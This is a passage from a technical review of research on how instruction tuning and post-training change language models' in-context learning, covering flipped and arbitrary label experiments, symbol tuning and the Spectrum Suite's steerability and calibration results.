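| Training data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
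|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| No few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 |

Demonstrations lowered the MMLU score by 8.6 points when the training data had no few-shot prompts, but raised it by 2.1 points when the data included them. This is good evidence that instruction tuning can damage a model's ability to use demonstrations and that a small change to the training data can prevent this. Including few-shot prompts also improves zero-shot performance, but by less, and not on BIG-Bench Hard.

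Iyer and colleagues got the opposite result with OPT. They added up to five demonstrations to some training items, leaving between 67% and 93% of items without any. The average five-shot score fell from 56.0 to between 51.6 and 55.0, depending on the version. The drop was concentrated in a few tasks that require the model to write its answer in a set form. On word analogies, for instance, the score fell from 55.9 to as low as 35.9. On MMLU, which is scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, the score rose slightly.

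The cause seems to have been formatting. Every training prompt separated its demonstrations with three line breaks, and the models had become too dependent on this separator. Using a different one at test time removed much of the problem. Longpre and colleagues varied the separators and the position of the instruction, which may be why their mixture worked. Iyer and colleagues left demonstrations out of their final models, so OPT-IML shows how tuning on instructions alone affects few-shot use.

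Models can also come to work best with the number of demonstrations used in training. Iyer and colleagues tested the 11-billion-weight Tk-Instruct, which was always trained with two demonstrations, on three types of task. It scored 46.1 with none, 65.3 with two and 58.4 with five. Wang and colleagues' smaller model did not get worse with four demonstrations, so the drop is not inevitable.

### Better answers without steeper learning

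If tuning makes a model learn more from demonstrations, its score should rise more between zero-shot and few-shot prompts than the base model's does. Iyer and colleagues' results allow this comparison for their largest model:

| Test | Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 standard datasets, up to 32 demonstrations | Base | 61.4 | 69.9 | +8.5 |
| | Tuned | 68.2 | 70.3 | +2.1 |
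| T0's test tasks, 5 demonstrations | Base | 46.5 | 48.8 | +2.3 |
| | Tuned | 53.2 | 55.6 | +2.4 |
| MMLU, 5 demonstrations | Base | 27.3 | 34.2 | +6.9 |
| | Tuned | 49.1 | 47.1 | −2.0 |
| MultiWoZ, 5 demonstrations | Base | 12.1 | 79.9 | +67.8 |
| | Tuned | 3.6 | 59.0 | +55.4 |

On the 14 standard datasets, tuning raised the zero-shot score by nearly seven points but the few-shot score by less than half a point. On T0's test tasks, the tuned model was ahead by the same amount with and without demonstrations. None of the four tests suggests that the tuned model gained noticeably more from demonstrations than the base model did.

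A smaller rise does not prove that the tuned model learns less, because demonstrations partly teach a base model that it should answer the question, and in what form. A tuned model already has this information, so the same demonstrations have less to add. This cannot explain the results on MultiWoZ, a task that requires tracking what a customer has asked for in a conversation. There the tuned model scored below its base with no demonstrations and about 21 points below it with five. For the 30-billion-weight version, the five-shot score fell from 87.6 to 40.0. These scores measure accuracy and word overlap. Measurements of loss give a fuller picture of how post-trained models use new information.

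Wei and colleagues trained a version of FLAN with up to 16 demonstrations per prompt, and adding demonstrations at test time improved its scores on every type of task. The gains were largest on tasks with complex outputs, such as translation. With demonstrations, performance also varied less between templates.

### How much of the ability is new

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, argue that instruction tuning makes a model's existing abilities easier to reach rather than teaching it new ones. They tuned the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on 20,000 examples from 37 of FLAN's tasks. They then compared each tuned model, given no demonstrations, with its base model, given correct demonstrations, on 21 tasks including inference, reading comprehension, translation, school mathematics and logic puzzles.

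They report a statistically significant correlation between the two sets of scores. Spearman's rank correlation, calculated from their average scores for the larger Llama model, is about 0.68. A value of 1 would mean that both models rank the tasks in the same order, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. From this they conclude that pretraining limits what tuned models can do.

The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion. The 21 tasks use different scales, and translation scores tend to be low for any model. On the 15 tasks scored by the share of correct answers, the correlation is about 0.50. Some tasks are also harder than others for every model. The tuned Llama model's scores correlate at 0.65 with those of the Mistral base model given demonstrations, although Mistral comes from a different company. If shared pretraining produced the correlation, it should be clearly stronger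 within one model family.

Their individual scores are more informative:

| Task | Chance | Base, no demonstrations | Base, with demonstrations | Tuned, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | – | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
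| Tracking shuffled objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

The tuning data included SNLI and BoolQ but not Social IQA, GSM8K, object tracking or three other tasks of unfamiliar types. On all six held-out tasks, the base model with demonstrations scored slightly higher than the tuned model without them. Tuning did not help where the base model failed even with demonstrations, as on object tracking. This fits the view that tuning, at least when brief, gives wider access to abilities the base model already has.

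The SNLI result is harder to explain as elicitation. The base model scored near chance with demonstrations, and tuning more than doubled its score. A simpler explanation is that the model learned something about inference from thousands of labelled examples. The ability may already have been there without the demonstrations drawing it out, but any improvement could be explained that way, which would make the elicitation claim impossible to disprove.

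In a further experiment, they trained a model to write its own demonstrations of a task before answering. They gave these demonstrations to the base model, which scored 54.1 on Social IQA and 52.0 on GSM8K, not far below its scores with real demonstrations. So for these tasks, the instruction gave the tuned model enough information to write examples of the intended task that the base model could use.

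### Following instructions with three demonstrations

A related dispute concerns open-ended requests, such as those for advice or an explanation. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) fed tuned models' answers to their base models, token by token. At more than three quarters of positions, the tuned model had chosen the base model's most likely next token. The differences were mostly stylistic, such as transitions and safety warnings.

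They then tried to get the same behaviour without training. Their method, URIAL, puts a short general instruction and three fixed examples of good answers before every request. On their own test set, base models with this prompt matched or beat some tuned models, including Mistral 7B's instruction-tuned version.

In reply, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that URIAL did worse than instruction tuning on MT-Bench, an established test that includes follow-up questions. The gap was larger with stronger base models. Results depended heavily on the decoding settings, which control how each token is chosen. Adding more high-quality demonstrations, some chosen by a search, narrowed the gap but did not close it. When both methods had only a few examples, putting them in the prompt was a reasonable alternative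 to fine-tuning on them.

Both papers are consistent with a base model that can already produce most of a good answer, but they disagree about how reliably a prompt can make it do so. Lin and colleagues' token comparison probably makes tuning look like a smaller change than it is, because the base model always continues text that the tuned model began. Once an answer has started, the next word is often obvious. On its own, the base model might have begun differently, and a difference in the first few tokens would be enough to produce a completely different text.

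### Elicitation can change the task

Even if instruction tuning adds no ability, it can change how a model learns from a prompt. The hidden-task formula has separate terms for the model's knowledge of each task and for the task prior, and elicitation changes only the prior.

Suppose someone asks a base model to label a film review. The model assigns 20% probability to labelling by overall opinion, 5% to the strict labeller's rule and 75% to other continuations, such as another request. After tuning, these probabilities become 98%, 1% and 1%. The tuned model can apply each rule only as well as the base model can, but it gives much better zero-shot answers.

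Tuning has meanwhile raised the odds against the strict rule, compared with the usual one, from 4:1 to 98:1. If each mixed review labelled "negative" favours the strict rule by 9:1, and a single demonstration is enough to rule out the other continuations, the base model will favour the strict rule after one demonstration and the tuned model only after three. Different tuning data might have produced 79% for the usual rule and 20% for the strict one, which would have improved the zero-shot answers and kept the odds at about 4:1.

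On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending for a passage, T0's median accuracy was 33.65% with instructions and 57.93% without them, using the same weights. Whether or not an instruction counts as one of Bateson's context markers, the instructions here made a tuned model worse at a task it could do, apparently by making an ordinary sentence completion look like a different task.

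## Whether demonstrations can override what labels normally mean

The labels in a few-shot prompt often give the task away. A model that sees "positive" and "negative" beside film reviews can classify a new review correctly without checking which review got which label. Its score then shows nothing about whether it can learn a new rule from the pairs. To find out, researchers change the labels:

| Review | Normal | Random | Flipped | Meaningless |
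|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast. | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| Two hours of my life I will not get back. | negative | negative | positive | bar |

Meaningless labels give a model no basis for expecting "foo" to mean favourable rather than unfavourable, so it has to learn the meaning from the demonstrations. The score mainly reflects how much the model learns from each review-label pair, and whether it infers that the labels depend on the reviews' opinions and not, say, their length.

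With flipped labels, the model must also overcome its expectation that "negative" means unfavourable. As in the earlier numerical example, the lower its prior for reversed labels, the more demonstrations it needs before it adopts them. If a model easily learns to use "foo" and "bar" as labels but fails with flipped labels, it can learn a mapping from the demonstrations, and the words' usual meanings cause the failure.

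### Random labels

The first surprising result was that models usually kept most of the benefit of demonstrations even when the labels were random. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced every label in a prompt with one drawn at random from the permitted labels. They tested six models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt and both the plain and channel methods. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

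Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. With the plain method, using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points. Prompts that listed only the inputs or only the labels did about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations. The demonstrations apparently helped by showing what sort of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

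Min, Lyu and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels, models may not learn new tasks from a prompt. Random labels are a weak test of this. Suppose each correctly labelled review multiplies the odds of the usual task over the reversed one by 9, and each wrongly labelled review divides them by 9. On a two-label task, random labels are right about half the time, so the factors roughly cancel and the odds stay near the prior, which favours the usual task. A model that used every label would therefore still do well. Some of the models were also barely better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

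Labels that are always wrong are a better test than random labels of whether a model uses the pairing between inputs and labels. In a follow-up on nine datasets, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong, so it was using the pairing to some extent. MetaICL still kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations. It was also the model least affected by random labels, losing between 0.1 and 0.9 points.

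Min, Lyu and colleagues suggest that meta-training teaches the model to rely on whatever is easiest to use, such as the format and the label words, and to ignore the rest. That is plausible, because MetaICL's training prompts kept the original label words, so the model had little to gain from using the input-label pairs.

### PaLM before and after instruction tuning

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and other Google researchers ran both of the more demanding tests. They used seven tasks:

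- judging the sentiment of film reviews
- judging the sentiment of financial news
- telling subjective from objective sentences
- sorting questions by type
- spotting duplicate questions
- natural language inference
- detecting hate speech

Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 for a task with two labels. The models came from the GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM and Flan-PaLM families, and each was tested on 100 items per dataset.

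In the flipped-label test, the researchers reversed a growing share of the labels in the demonstrations but left the test answers unchanged. A model that perfectly followed fully reversed labels would therefore score 0%, and one that ignored them would score as well as before. The accuracy of the largest InstructGPT model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The GPT-3 models fell no lower than about chance.

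The researchers concluded that the ability to override a label's meaning emerges in larger models. But size alone can't explain the pattern, because the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, behaved so much like the small models that they classed it as "small".

PaLM and Flan-PaLM allow a cleaner comparison, because Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning on a mixture that included few-shot prompts with ordinary labels. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8-billion-weight Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points on average and nearly matched the 62-billion-weight PaLM. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell below chance. Instruction tuning had made the model better at learning an arbitrary rule from demonstrations but worse at learning one that contradicts the labels' meaning.

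Instruction tuning made models worse at overriding labels' usual meanings more consistently than it made them better at learning from meaningless labels. On every dataset and at every size, Flan-PaLM followed the usual meanings more than PaLM did. With meaningless labels, the 8-billion-weight Flan-PaLM scored 28 points higher than PaLM on film reviews but 23 points lower on classifying sentences as subjective or objective. With only one demonstration per class, Flan-PaLM scored near 0% on most datasets, perhaps because it wrote something other than "foo" or "bar".

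Instruction tuning does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels better than any PaLM model. Nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly which base model it came from, so the comparison cannot show whether tuning helped or hurt it. The details of the training probably matter. Flan-PaLM was trained on many prompts with useful demonstrations, but "negative" kept its ordinary meaning in them.

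### A low prior or evidence that stops adding up

A lower prior for reversed tasks could explain why Flan-PaLM does worse with flipped labels only if that prior were extremely low. Even if each of the 32 demonstrations favoured the reversed task by only 1.5 to 1, together they would multiply its odds by about 430,000. At 9 to 1, they would multiply its odds by about 3 × 10^30. Unless the prior was low enough to offset this, Flan-PaLM must have given these demonstrations less weight than ones that fit the labels' meaning, or each additional demonstration must have had less effect than the one before.

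Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found signs of such a limit. With flipped labels, models learned the reversed rule well enough to beat guessing. But their predictions stopped improving, and even with the longest prompts the models were much less certain than with normal labels. A low prior only delays learning, so it cannot explain why the predictions stopped improving. Models also learned arbitrary labels more slowly than normal ones but faster than flipped ones. In *Larger Language Models*, one mid-sized InstructGPT model scored 74 points higher on film reviews with meaningless labels than with flipped ones, counting answers that followed the flip as correct.

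Other familiar words in the prompt can have a similar effect. The Google researchers usually marked the parts of each demonstration "Input" and "Output". When they kept the meaningless labels but used descriptive words such as "Review" and "Sentiment" instead, the smallest Codex model did worse, while the largest hardly changed. The descriptive words may have steered the smaller model toward the usual answers instead of helping it learn the new ones. Such words help on ordinary tasks, where Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that replacing them with generic names made both base and instruction-tuned models perform worse.

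### Symbol tuning

If ordinary labels let a model ignore the input-label pairs in its prompt, training it with arbitrary labels should force it to use those pairs. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried this on Flan-PaLM in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They took 22 classification datasets, removed the instructions, and replaced the labels in each prompt with symbols from a set of about 30,000 integers, letter combinations and words. In one prompt, favourable reviews might be labelled "walnut" and unfavourable ones "5132". The next prompt would use different symbols, so memorising them would not help. Each prompt had 2 to 10 demonstrations per class.

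This took little training. The largest model needed only 1,000 steps, about six hours on 512 chips. The researchers then tested the models on 11 datasets that neither this training nor the earlier instruction tuning had used. They gave four demonstrations per class and chose symbols that were new to the models. The table shows average accuracy before and after symbol tuning, where guessing would give 42.4%:

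| Flan-PaLM model | Natural labels, with instruction | Natural labels only | Symbols, with instruction | Symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 62B, longer pretraining | 77.3 → 78.9 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 56.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 62.1 |
| 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

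All four models improved with arbitrary symbols. With natural labels, the three larger models improved slightly, but the 8B model lost 6.3 and 7.3 points. It seems to have learned to ignore what labels mean even when their meaning would have helped.

The skill also extended beyond classification to kinds of puzzles that were not in the training, such as working out from four examples that a rule removes the last item of a list. Symbol tuning raised accuracy on these puzzles by 18.2 points for the 8B model and 3.6 for the 540B model.

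Flipped-label scores in this paper run in the opposite direction from those in *Larger Language Models*. Wei, Hou and colleagues flipped the test answers along with the demonstrations, so a high score means that a model followed the flip. Under the earlier scoring, PaLM's 31% meant that it gave the reversed answer up to 69% of the time. Here, 31% would mean that a model gave the reversed answer only 31% of the time. The averages below cover six two-label datasets, and guessing would give 50%:

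| Flan-PaLM model | Before | After more instruction tuning | After symbol tuning | Gain from symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 26.5 | 26.3 | 53.0 | +26.5 |
| 62B | 23.8 | 24.2 | 57.5 | +33.7 |
| 62B, longer pretraining | 27.3 | 26.5 | 62.3 | +35.0 |
| 540B | 20.7 | 19.2 | 54.7 | +34.0 |

Symbol tuning improved the three standard models by 26.5 to 34.0 points, although its training data included no flipped labels. Additional instruction tuning for the same number of steps made almost no difference, so the gain came from the symbol-tuning data.

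But the final scores were mostly close to chance. Symbol tuning largely stopped the models from defaulting to the labels' usual meanings, but it didn't make them reliable at applying the reversed ones. On three of the six datasets, including one about complaints on Twitter, symbol-tuned models followed the flipped labels much better than chance. On average they matched or slightly beat the original PaLM models, so symbol tuning roughly restored the ability to follow flipped labels that the models had lost in instruction tuning.

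The kind of symbol used in training mattered a great deal. For the 8B model:

| Symbols used in training | Flipped labels | Natural labels, with instruction | Symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 63.9 | 44.2 |
| Integers | 33.3 | 66.9 | 53.5 |
| Letter combinations | 34.3 | 63.5 | 54.7 |
| Words | 54.8 | 60.6 | 54.9 |

All three kinds of label were about equally good at teaching the model to learn arbitrary labels. Only words greatly improved its score with flipped labels, but they were also the only kind that clearly lowered its score with natural ones. A model trained with "walnut" as the label for a favourable review has to disregard the word's meaning, whereas integers have little meaning to disregard. Learning from the pairs and disregarding what labels mean are therefore partly separate skills, and the 8B model's losses seem to come from learning to disregard meaning.

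The 62B model, by contrast, improved in both settings after training on words alone. Its flipped-label score rose from 23.8 to 54.2, and its score with natural labels and an instruction rose from 74.3 to 77.3. It could apparently use a label's meaning when the demonstrations agreed with that meaning and rely on it less when they didn't.

The same separation appeared when symbol data was mixed with ordinary instruction data. A 16% share of symbol data was enough to substantially change performance with arbitrary labels, and larger shares added little. Performance with flipped labels, however, kept improving as the share grew.

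Training on unfamiliar labels did not make the models better at using demonstrations when the researchers assigned each demonstration a random symbol, so that the pairs followed no rule. MetaICL and symbol tuning both train models on demonstrations of many tasks, but models trained with MetaICL came to ignore which label went with which input, while symbol-tuned models came to rely on it. The most obvious reason is that symbol tuning removed easier clues to the task, such as meaningful labels.

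### The same tests on newer models

PaLM and Flan-PaLM date from 2022. Later repetitions mostly use open models, which are much smaller than the 540-billion-weight PaLM. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with between 1 and 12 billion weights, including the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives their accuracy against the true labels after eight flipped demonstrations, so a lower score means that the model followed the flip more often:

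| Task | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 37.4 | 47.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 41.1 | 48.4 |
| Hate speech | 34.6 | 53.7 |
| Duplicate questions | 60.1 | 71.6 |
| Paraphrases | 54.4 | 44.7 |

The base model followed the flipped labels more often than the tuned model on four of the five two-label tasks, which agrees with the PaLM result. The exception was the paraphrase task, where the tuned model may be weaker in general, since it also did worse with correct labels. On two inference tasks with three labels, the two versions were nearly equal.

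The prompts may have exaggerated the difference, because each began with an instruction to classify the text in the usual way. Flipped demonstrations contradicted this instruction as well as the labels' meaning, and tuning had taught one of the two models to follow instructions.

The accuracies in Krishna Kumar's paper suggest that models of this size can override the meaning of labels, although the paper concludes that they cannot. Its main measure is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its reverse, which no answer can do. The base Llama model gave the reversed answer on about 63% of SST-2 reviews. Its accuracy against the true labels was still falling quickly when the experiment stopped, from 83.4% after two flipped demonstrations to 66.4% after four and 37.4% after eight.

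With enough demonstrations, models can adopt reversed labels. Bigelow and colleagues showed this by flipping the labels on financial news, although the model needed far more demonstrations than it had needed to adopt a personality. Their formula for priors and evidence predicted these results too, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports that flipped labels influenced larger models more than smaller ones, both in chat models and in the original versions without instruction tuning.

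Models other than transformers can also learn to override what labels normally mean. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that state-space models learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. These models carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. Transformers improved the most with more demonstrations.

When a prompt is not enough to make a model follow reversed labels, developers can fine-tune it to do so. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) covers a task in which the model says whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone worked badly, and fine-tuning worked much better, especially when the training prompts included demonstrations.

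### Copying an example or applying a definition

A model can also get the right answer by copying a similar demonstration without working out the rule. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, devised a test to distinguish copying from applying the rule. Each prompt defines endings for invented words. For example, "big" might add "-or", "one" might add "-um" and "many" might add "-nak". The prompt shows the form for "big one" and asks for "big many" with a new word, "wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings from the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt and have no usual meaning, so this is a harder variant of the "foo" and "bar" test.

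Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three were in between. Model size did not determine which answer a model preferred. Pythia-12B, an older open model, mostly copied, while the newer and smaller Qwen3-1.7B mostly applied the definitions. When the models had to write the answer instead of choosing between candidates, Qwen3-8B was right on 93% of prompts and Pythia-12B on 3%.

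Yang and colleagues tracked the skill through pretraining using saved versions of the models. They blocked each model from reading particular words in the prompt as it answered and measured how much its preference between the two answers changed. Early versions of OLMo-2-7B depended most on the ending in the closest example. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training, the requested word, "many" in this example, became more important. But accuracy at choosing among four answers did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a fresh set of prompts. A model's use of its prompt can therefore change for a long time while its accuracy stays flat. Most of the other models that learned the task followed the same order.

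One experiment tested what kind of training produces the skill by continuing the pretraining of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, for a billion tokens. One run replaced 3% of the text with artificial documents that defined word endings and then used them. By the end, the model wrote the correct form on 99.4% of prompts, compared with 1.3% after ordinary text alone. Real passages that defined a term and used it later had no such effect. The model seems to have needed practice at answering questions from definitions, not just at reading them.

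In another experiment, a language model rewrote real documents as short exercises that could only be answered from a definition or rule in the text. Some exercises used made-up symbols as labels, and others contradicted ordinary usage, for instance by swapping the names of American states. After fine-tuning on 57 million tokens of these exercises, SmolLM2-1.7B classified text with made-up labels more accurately than a copy trained on the original documents, by 17.6 points on TREC (a set of questions to sort by type), 17.2 on DBpedia and 3.7 on Yahoo. It was also more accurate on all three datasets when the ordinary labels were swapped, by 3.6 to 13.6 points across two training runs. The exercises included neither the datasets nor their labels.

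These exercises improved performance with both meaningless and swapped labels, so fine-tuning does not inevitably produce Flan-PaLM's mixed result. However, Yang and colleagues did not compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and they tried the exercises only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

The improvement was also narrow. The exercises did not help the model with word endings, and they lowered its scores on some tests of reasoning about relationships described in the prompt. The artificial documents had made its use of word endings nearly perfect, but they lowered its accuracy on film reviews with swapped labels by 3.2 points.

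## Loss of in-context flexibility after post-training

Users give a model information it could not have known, such as how they write emails or what they think about taxes, more often than they ask it to call good films "negative". Sorensen and colleagues tested whether post-trained models use such information as well as their base models do. On many tasks the post-trained models do worse, but the size of the loss depends heavily on how one measures it.

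### Eliciting an answer and steering toward one

Suppose a prompt lists three countries with their capitals and then asks for the capital of Australia. The examples show what kind of answer to give, but the model already learned in training that the capital is Canberra. This use of a prompt is capability elicitation. Here, assigning nearly all the probability to Canberra before processing any examples doesn't make the model less accurate.

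Suppose the prompt contains a woman's answers to five survey questions and asks how she answered a sixth, whether most people can be trusted. General knowledge isn't enough to determine her answer, so the model should start with its probability spread over the possible answers and shift it based on what the other five show about her. In-context steerability is this ability to use new information in the prompt to override prior expectations and match a new source of outputs. In the hidden-task formula, each respondent is a task. A steerable model needs a prior that gives some probability to many different respondents, and it has to give enough weight to the answers in the prompt.

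Many prompts both elicit an ability and steer the model. The strict labeller's reviews, for example, elicit a general ability to judge opinions and steer the model toward one person's rule.

### The Spectrum Suite

To measure steerability, Sorensen and colleagues compiled the Spectrum Suite, which has over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources. Many tasks involve differences between people, such as their opinions or which of two chatbot answers they prefer. Others consist of interchangeable texts (such as poems in a given form), random draws from a distribution, or problems that require reasoning under uncertainty. Each prompt has a task description followed by a series of examples.

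The comparison covered the base and instruction-tuned releases of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The base models got a plain prompt. The tuned models got the same prompt and two chat-style versions, and only the best of the three results counted, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Prompts had to fit in 1,024 tokens, which allowed only two examples for some tasks and 55 for another.

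The tuned model was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons, significantly more accurate in 7, and not significantly different in 33. The paper doesn't account for the remaining comparison. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training optimises.

The same experiment on eight tests of general ability gave a different result. Tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons, lowered it in 2 and made no significant difference in 13 (again, one comparison is missing). Tuned models can evidently still do well on such questions when the prompt contains demonstrations, but this doesn't show that the demonstrations helped, since the models might have done as well without them.

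### A large rise in loss and a small change in accuracy

The harm looks much greater when measured by loss. On tasks with fixed answers, tuning made the loss worse in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it made the loss worse in 11 comparisons, left it unchanged in 11 and improved it in 3. On tasks with written answers, the loss was worse in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in only 2.

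Three of the tasks show how far the two measures can diverge. The model predicts a person's answers to the World Values Survey, a person's preferences between chatbot answers, or a person's judgements in a "number game" about which numbers belong together:

| Task | Model | Accuracy (%), base → tuned | Loss, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values survey | Gemma | 42.1 → 40.4 | 1.50 → 4.10 |
| | Qwen | 41.1 → 40.6 | 1.74 → 4.35 |
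| | Llama | 41.6 → 39.4 | 1.57 → 1.76 |
| Chatbot preferences | Gemma | 38.0 → 44.6 | 1.62 → 4.94 |
| | Qwen | 52.0 → 46.3 | 1.47 → 4.39 |
| | Llama | 36.0 → 39.5 | 1.76 → 1.77 |
| Number game | Gemma | 64.3 → 65.6 | 0.71 → 1.80 |
| | Qwen | 69.8 → 71.0 | 0.70 → 1.28 |
| | Llama | 62.5 → 67.5 | 0.86 → 0.77 |

A loss of 1.50 means that the model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 22%, and a loss of 4.10 means about 1.7%. Yet Gemma's top choice on the survey was correct almost as often after tuning as before. The tuned model assigns nearly all its probability to one answer, which is wrong about 60% of the time, and negative log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Tuning also widened the average gap between Gemma's confidence and its accuracy on this task from 1.5 to 22.3 percentage points.

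These tasks are among five multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues held out to test their own method. Averaged over the five tasks and three model families, accuracy was 42.6% for the base models and 42.7% for the tuned ones, while the loss rose from 1.58 to 3.73. Across the whole suite, accuracy fell more often than it rose, so there is some real drop, but a count of significant differences does not show how large it is.

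A tuned model could learn from the examples in a prompt as well as before and still have a very high loss because it is overconfident whatever the prompt contains. Softening all its probabilities by a constant factor would then fix most of the problem. The reported scores also average over different numbers of examples, so they combine the model's starting guess with how much it learns from each example. The study is therefore stronger evidence that tuning damages calibration than that it slows learning from the prompt.

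### How Spectrum Tuning works

Sorensen and colleagues also developed a form of meta-training to undo the damage. Spectrum Tuning starts from a base model and works as follows:

1. Pick a task, such as one person's survey answers.
2. Write out its description, followed by its examples in random order. One time in five, leave out the description.
3. Compute the loss on the outputs and the markers that end them, ignoring the description and the inputs. If there is no description, ignore the first output too, since the model has so little to go on.
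4. Adjust the weights, and go through the training data only once.

Like He and colleagues' method for long prompts, this method scores every answer in the sequence, but most of its data have no single right answer. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by matching the whole range of likely outputs. For later outputs, it does best by narrowing that range as far as the examples justify. A single pass over the data helps because the model can start to memorise outputs it sees repeatedly.

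On tasks from new sources, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was unchanged in 10, higher in 3 and lower in 2. On written answers, the method matched the base model in 28 comparisons, did better in 4 and did worse in 1. So it mostly preserves the base model's steerability and improves its calibration.

A lower loss does not always mean that the model has learned more from the examples. On a flight-choice task, Spectrum Tuning lowered Llama's loss from 1.45 to 1.12, but accuracy fell from 42.0% to 33.4%. If each question offers three flights, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, a model that gave each flight a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.10. Llama seems to have learned to spread its probability almost evenly across the flights, without learning which ones the traveller preferred.

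The gains in variety were larger. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, each model wrote 100 responses from a description alone. The Spectrum-tuned Gemma produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for the better of the other two versions. Spectrum-tuned models also matched known distributions of answers, such as those of survey populations, better than their base versions in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. On general capability tests, though, they scored close to their base versions and below the developers' tuned releases.

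Changing which outputs were scored during training had little effect on steerability. Scoring only the last output, as MetaICL does, raised the multiple-choice loss by 2%, and scoring only the first, as in instruction tuning, raised it by 3%. Scoring only the last output had a larger effect on variety, cutting the number of different valid answers from 36.7 to 17.1 when no examples were given. Starting from the instruction-tuned weights instead of the base weights worked fairly well. The loss was 8% higher than with the standard method, compared with more than two and a half times as high for the instruction-tuned releases themselves.

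### Possible causes

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three explanations, which could all be partly right. Instruction tuning may give models such strong expectations that demonstrations can hardly override them. It may train models too heavily on tasks with one correct answer. Developers may also have fitted their models too closely to particular benchmarks.

One of their experiments counts against a simple version of the second explanation. They trained a base model on 3,900 sequences of ordinary capability questions in the Spectrum Tuning format, and another on 3,900 sequences from the Spectrum Suite. Both had the same multiple-choice loss on the steerability tests, and their accuracy differed by about 1%. Training on the capability questions did reduce variety, but single-answer tasks need not harm steerability when the training prompts include several examples and the training is short.

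Another possible cause is that instruction data seldom require a model to rely on its prompt. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that examples whose answers depend on supplied context were rare in three instruction datasets. Marking these examples during training improved performance on tasks that require using the context. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), Goyal and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on questions it could already answer made it rely more on its memory. The contrast between MetaICL and symbol tuning is also consistent with this explanation.

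### Which stage of post-training does the harm

The main weakness of the Spectrum Suite comparison is that it tests only finished releases. Each model went through several training stages on data its developers chose, so the results cannot show whether preference tuning or the earlier supervised training caused the harm. Llama's loss rose much less, which suggests that the details of the training recipe matter.

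There is a mathematical reason to suspect preference tuning. In its ideal form, it gives a response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

π(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

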